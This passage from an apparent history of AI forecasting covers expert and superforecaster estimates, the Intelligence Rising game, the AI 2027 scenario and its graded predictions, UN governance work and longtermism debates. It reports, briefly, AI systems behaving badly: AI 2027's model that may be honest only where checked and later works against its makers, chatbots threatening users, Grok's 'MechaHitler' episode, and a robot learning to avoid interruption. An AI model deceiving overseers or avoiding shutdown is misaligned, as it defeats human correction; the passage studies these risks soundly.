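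The AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Because they gave numbers, the two groups could see exactly how far apart they were, which a set of scenarios would not have shown. But even with numbers, months of paid argument hardly narrowed the gap. The experts may have entered the field because they were already worried, and the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next few months.

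Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Participants also underestimated progress on other tests of AI, the superforecasters more than the experts.

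When the institute reviewed the short-range questions in 2025, it found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and that people with better scores were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. So the experts' better guesses about AI progress do not show that their 3% was right. A machine can win a mathematics medal whatever its goals are, and winning one does not show whether people could correct it. The result does matter for timing, because if capable machines arrive ten years sooner than skilled forecasters expected, people have ten fewer years to work out how to control them.

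## Methods and people cross between the fields, 2015 to 2026

By the late 2010s some AI-safety researchers had found that probability estimates were of limited use to them. They had no earlier cases of machines overtaking people to count, and a single probability of disaster doesn't show how much the outcome depends on how companies and governments react to one another. Futurists had worked on such problems since the 1960s, so the safety researchers borrowed Delphi surveys, role-play and scenarios from them. Meanwhile, professional futurists began to study advanced AI, mainly as something for governments to regulate.

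### A vocabulary and a list of questions

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to give futurists and AI researchers shared terms. They thought terms like "human-level AI" drew attention to whether a machine resembled a person, when a machine very unlike a person could still change society. They preferred "transformative AI" but divided it into levels, because people were using the term for everything from better banking software to a new industrial revolution.

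| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | One important part of life | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Most of the economy and daily life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The whole course of human life | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, so that even a determined group with plenty of resources could not undo it. For example, people could not give up electricity now without enormous loss of life.

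The levels are useful because they require anyone who claims that AI will transform society to specify how much. But they measure only the size of the effects, not who is in control. A machine that ends poverty on its owners' instructions and one that takes over the world against their wishes both count as radically transformative, so a workshop could use the whole scheme without raising the alignment problem. The article did reach a futures studies audience, since *Futures* published the final version in 2022.

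Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues also used Delphi in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), to decide what people who forecast AI should study rather than to date inventions. They had noticed that *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the leading journal in its field, had published few broad studies of AI's future. They invited 32 experts, mostly in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, along with two who had run foresight exercises on AI. Fifteen experts suggested questions and methods, and twelve of those experts then rated the combined list from 1 to 5.

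On average, the experts rated the questions 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for how feasible they were to answer. Their priorities included how to check a forecast before its date arrives, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the tests used to measure AI are.

Twelve people are a small panel, and Sackman would have asked how the organisers chose them. But this was a better use of Delphi than guessing the year a thinking machine would arrive. Researchers can judge whether a suggested question is worth studying without waiting decades, and they can ignore it if they disagree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues hoped the answers would help safety researchers set priorities, but their agenda was about predicting AI, and the work of controlling it remained with those researchers.

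### Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin, a researcher on global risks at Cambridge, came to role-play after finding fault with most of the alternatives. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), he complains that novels and films have to entertain, that they usually give the AI a robot's body, and that nobody holds their creators to account for misleading people. He writes that experts argue carefully within their own disciplines but predict poorly, and that surveys record what people believe but not why. He found workshops, scenarios and role-plays the most promising, provided they were realistic and used data. An earlier version of the paper led directly to Intelligence Rising, a game he developed with Gruetzemacher and others.

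Teams play the leaders of governments and AI companies. Each round covers a couple of years. During a round, each team chooses its policies, some of them secret, and which technologies to research. Facilitators decide what happens, rolling dice when the result is uncertain, and describe how the world has changed before the next round starts. A team can put effort into safety, but a rival that doesn't may get ahead.

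In 2025 *Futures* published a paper by Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues on what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams made the game world unstable, and good endings usually required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered more than many players expected, because teams could steal technology from each other.

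Results from the game are evidence about how people behave when they can see the rules. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the designers had to decide how research leads to powerful machines and how much safety work reduces the danger. Players can fund alignment research, but the facilitators decide whether it succeeds, so the game in effect depends on someone outside the room knowing how to do it.

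A minister can still learn something from the game that a briefing would not teach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises from 2024 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most valuable intellectual work as well as people. The players' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

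### A scenario with dates

The best-known futures exercise by people in AI safety is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It describes an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems chiefly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to improve its methods 50% faster. By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace. During 2027, the company's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.

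Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and, in 2021, had written a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. Eli Lifland came from competitive forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, where Gordon and Helmer had surveyed their experts sixty years earlier.

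The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because the ending turned out badly, they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

Herman Kahn would have recognised most of the method behind AI 2027. But Shell's planners avoided forecasts, and the AI 2027 team said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They dated the events, gave figures for many of them, and published separate studies of how fast AI might improve and what goals it might acquire. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. They thought the pace during that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the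 scenario.

The plot also depends on the machines' goals. OpenBrain writes a document describing how its model should behave and trains the model to follow it, but cannot check whether the training worked. The model may be honest on principle, or only about things its trainers can verify. The endings differ in whether the company slows down after its staff find evidence that a later model is working against them.

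### Objections to *AI 2027*

Yudkowsky had complained that futurists tell detailed stories, even though every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Lifland accepts this point in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that working through a specific case is valuable even if the case is improbable. This is a fair defence of writing a scenario, but it fits less well with a goal of predictive accuracy, and readers can easily forget the difference over fifty pages of story.

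The two endings also share their most doubtful assumption, that AI research speeds up enormously in 2027. Pierre Wack would probably have wanted a story in which it didn't. Kokotajlo and his colleagues left alternative scenarios to their readers and offered prizes for the best ones.

Critics found faults in the models behind the dates. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that one of them assumed AI's abilities would grow faster than exponentially. This assumption made the model predict an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The team later conceded that people strongly disagree about the assumption and that it can vastly change the predictions. The team also found an error in a graph they had shared.

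Inference Magazine's reviewer suggests reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction from the culture of the AI laboratories, which has "quasi-religious expectations", and recommends it on both readings. The religious comparison may help explain the story's appeal, but it has no bearing on whether OpenBrain could check its model's honesty.

Another objection is that such a story might help bring about what it describes. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that forecasts can fulfil themselves by influencing markets and decision-makers. She is an AI researcher who has adopted the futurists' outlook, and she wants AI to help the public and officials explore many futures because, in her view, predictions "close off the future". An official who reads that China will steal OpenBrain's model may decide to race harder or to negotiate, so the story could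 make what it describes more or less likely.

### How its milestones compare with events

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* gave dates and figures, so people could start checking its predictions within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the team's later updates report the results.

| In the scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing real software by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
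| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of other companies | The lead was 0–2 months |
| AI speeds up programming in early 2026 | The team judged this "very on-point" |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About right |
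| The leader can keep out major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Not yet |

The team marked its own work, which is a reason for caution, but it published the misses along with the hits. In February 2026 it put progress on the measurable items at about 65% of the predicted pace. The story has coding fully automated at about the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, which are 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace these would take:

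21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

By the summer the team had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the story's pace, the real world covered fifteen months of the story in the twenty months to December 2026, which put it about where OpenBrain is in July 2026. The most dramatic events were therefore still ahead, both by the real date and by the equivalent date in the story.

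Some of the story's events happened much as described. OpenBrain's coding model in the story is also good at hacking, and in April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The story's account of China is harder to judge. In November 2026 an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. So some people in Beijing saw how much was at stake, but the essay responded with a warning, while the story's Chinese leaders respond by joining the race.

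Most other forecasters instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, had also underestimated progress.

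The marks mostly concern speed. Few of the story's claims about machines' goals can be checked yet, and the team may have been too optimistic about one that can. It expected no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened and abused users. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The team was unsure how to count this, since users had partly provoked it.

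### The team's revisions

When Kokotajlo started writing, the story's dates were close to his own median. By late 2025 his median had moved to about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" up from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team defines this as an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than give it up.

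A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a simpler way to estimate the date. It starts from "uplift", the number of times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo put this at 2 and assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings:

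4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or spring 2028

Anyone can put in other numbers. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the present uplift, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Starting from that value, the excess has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to early 2030.

The starting figure is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people are poor judges of this. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Kokotajlo was struck that his other methods gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased.

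The forecasters revised their estimates in both directions, and a forecaster who never revises is ignoring the evidence. Some readers may still take the changes as a sign that the forecasters do not know what they are doing. The title causes more trouble than the revisions, because most people will remember only the year in it.

### What RAND concluded in 2026

The review by Sarma and colleagues brings the subject back to RAND. Language models wrote most of its text, and the researchers checked it and corrected errors, including references to papers that did not exist.

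Forecasts about intelligent machines still depend on how the question is worded, as Gordon and Helmer found in 1964. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question also covers whether people would use the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain the 69-year gap. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before.

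Sarma and colleagues put little trust in any particular year predicted for AGI, because nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, single teams build most of the influential forecasting models, and outsiders seldom test those models. They have more confidence in the growth of computing power and investment, and in the movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios, as defence planners do for an invasion of Taiwan, and to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider, such as AI doing more than half of AI research.

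They also want more conditional forecasts. An official who knows that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would reduce that chance. Gordon and Helmer had designed cross-impact analysis for such questions half a century earlier.

Their review treats the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as having little practical importance. That may be true for an agency that has to prepare for both, but for alignment researchers in early 2026, the three extra years would be most of the time they had left.

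### The Millennium Project and the United Nations

Futurists' largest effort on advanced AI came from the Millennium Project, an international network that Jerome Glenn helped found in 1996 along with Theodore Gordon, who had run the 1964 study. The project first asked 55 experts 22 questions about how to govern the transition to AGI. It then had participants rate possible rules for developers, governments, users and the United Nations, using an online form of Delphi that shows them the group's answers as they come in.

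One of the questions was what initial conditions AGI would need so that humanity would like any superintelligence that grew out of it. Bostrom had asked nearly the same thing in 2003 about a superintelligence's first goal. The Millennium Project then asked which rules governments should adopt to secure such conditions.

Glenn then took the subject to the United Nations. He chaired a panel for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a body of the assembly's former presidents. The panel brought the two fields together, as its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its report, published in May 2025, recommended a global observatory to watch for AGI, a system for certifying that AI is safe, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. In August the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, but this owed little to Glenn's report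 because governments had already agreed to do it in 2024.

This was serious work on loss of control, and it reached people whom most alignment researchers never meet. But it depends on technical work that others have to do, because an inspector can refuse to certify an unsafe system only if there is a test that the system would fail. OpenBrain's managers had no such test, and in 2026 the real companies didn't have a reliable one either.

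### Futurists on longtermism

Other futurists were more interested in the people who worried about AI. Many of those people were longtermists, who hold that the interests of future generations matter as much as ours and that preventing human extinction is therefore enormously important. *Treacherous Utopia*, published in the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' magazine FARSIGHT, describes the dispute over longtermism.

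Émile Torres, a philosopher who worked among longtermists before turning against them, argues that if the future might contain trillions of happy people, almost any sacrifice now can seem justified, including violence. Torres's example comes from AI, where Yudkowsky had written that countries should be willing to attack data centres that break an international ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres also thinks planning for the very distant future is foolish, like steering round a bend by looking at a point three miles ahead.

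Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. He thought critics should judge what people actually propose, since any ideal, including justice and care for the environment, is dangerous if taken far enough. He recommended dividing effort between several moral views in case one of them is wrong.

Torres has identified a real danger in calculations with enormous numbers, and rationalists have worried about it too. But the case for alignment research no longer depends on counting trillions of descendants. If the machines may arrive within ten years, most people who would suffer from a mistake are already alive. Torres's argument is about how far people may go to prevent a catastrophe, so someone could accept all of it and still want to know how to make a machine accept correction.

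Some researchers would rather combine the two approaches, and have proposed that longtermists use participatory methods, in which members of the public help write several desirable futures and then criticise them. This would partly answer Torres's complaint that a small group of very similar people had decided what a good future was. It might also help with the question of whose wishes a machine should follow, which Yudkowsky left open in 2004.

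### Technical work at the edge of the profession

The Millennium Project's studies and the Copenhagen debate deal with rules, institutions and values. Neither includes an experiment on an AI system or a method for training one. The only futures organisations that have done technical work are bodies whose membership of the profession is doubtful.

Sarma and colleagues list RAND among the organisations that test what AI systems can do, independently of the companies that build them. These tests are technical and help people notice dangerous machines, but measuring a machine's abilities is different from giving it the right goals. RAND is also now a general policy research organisation. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler helped to found, has paid for technical research on AI safety, but it developed around nanotechnology, outside futures studies.

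The strongest counterexample is the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, which was founded with money from James Martin and closed in April 2024. FARSIGHT calls Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord "prominent futurists". If they count as futurists, a futures institute did technical alignment research for years.

In 2016, for example, its researcher Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published a paper on machines that people need to interrupt. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, its owners switch it off and bring it in, so it earns less reward for working outside. It may then learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Armstrong and Orseau worked out how to stop interruptions from influencing certain learning programs in this way, and showed that one common type already met their conditions.

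This is a small, precise result on the problem Norbert Wiener raised in 1960, and other researchers could check the mathematics and try to extend it. Armstrong had also written about the track record of predictions about AI, so he worked on both forecasting and engineering questions. But he had trained as a mathematician, Orseau worked for an AI company, and neither had come to the problem through futures studies.
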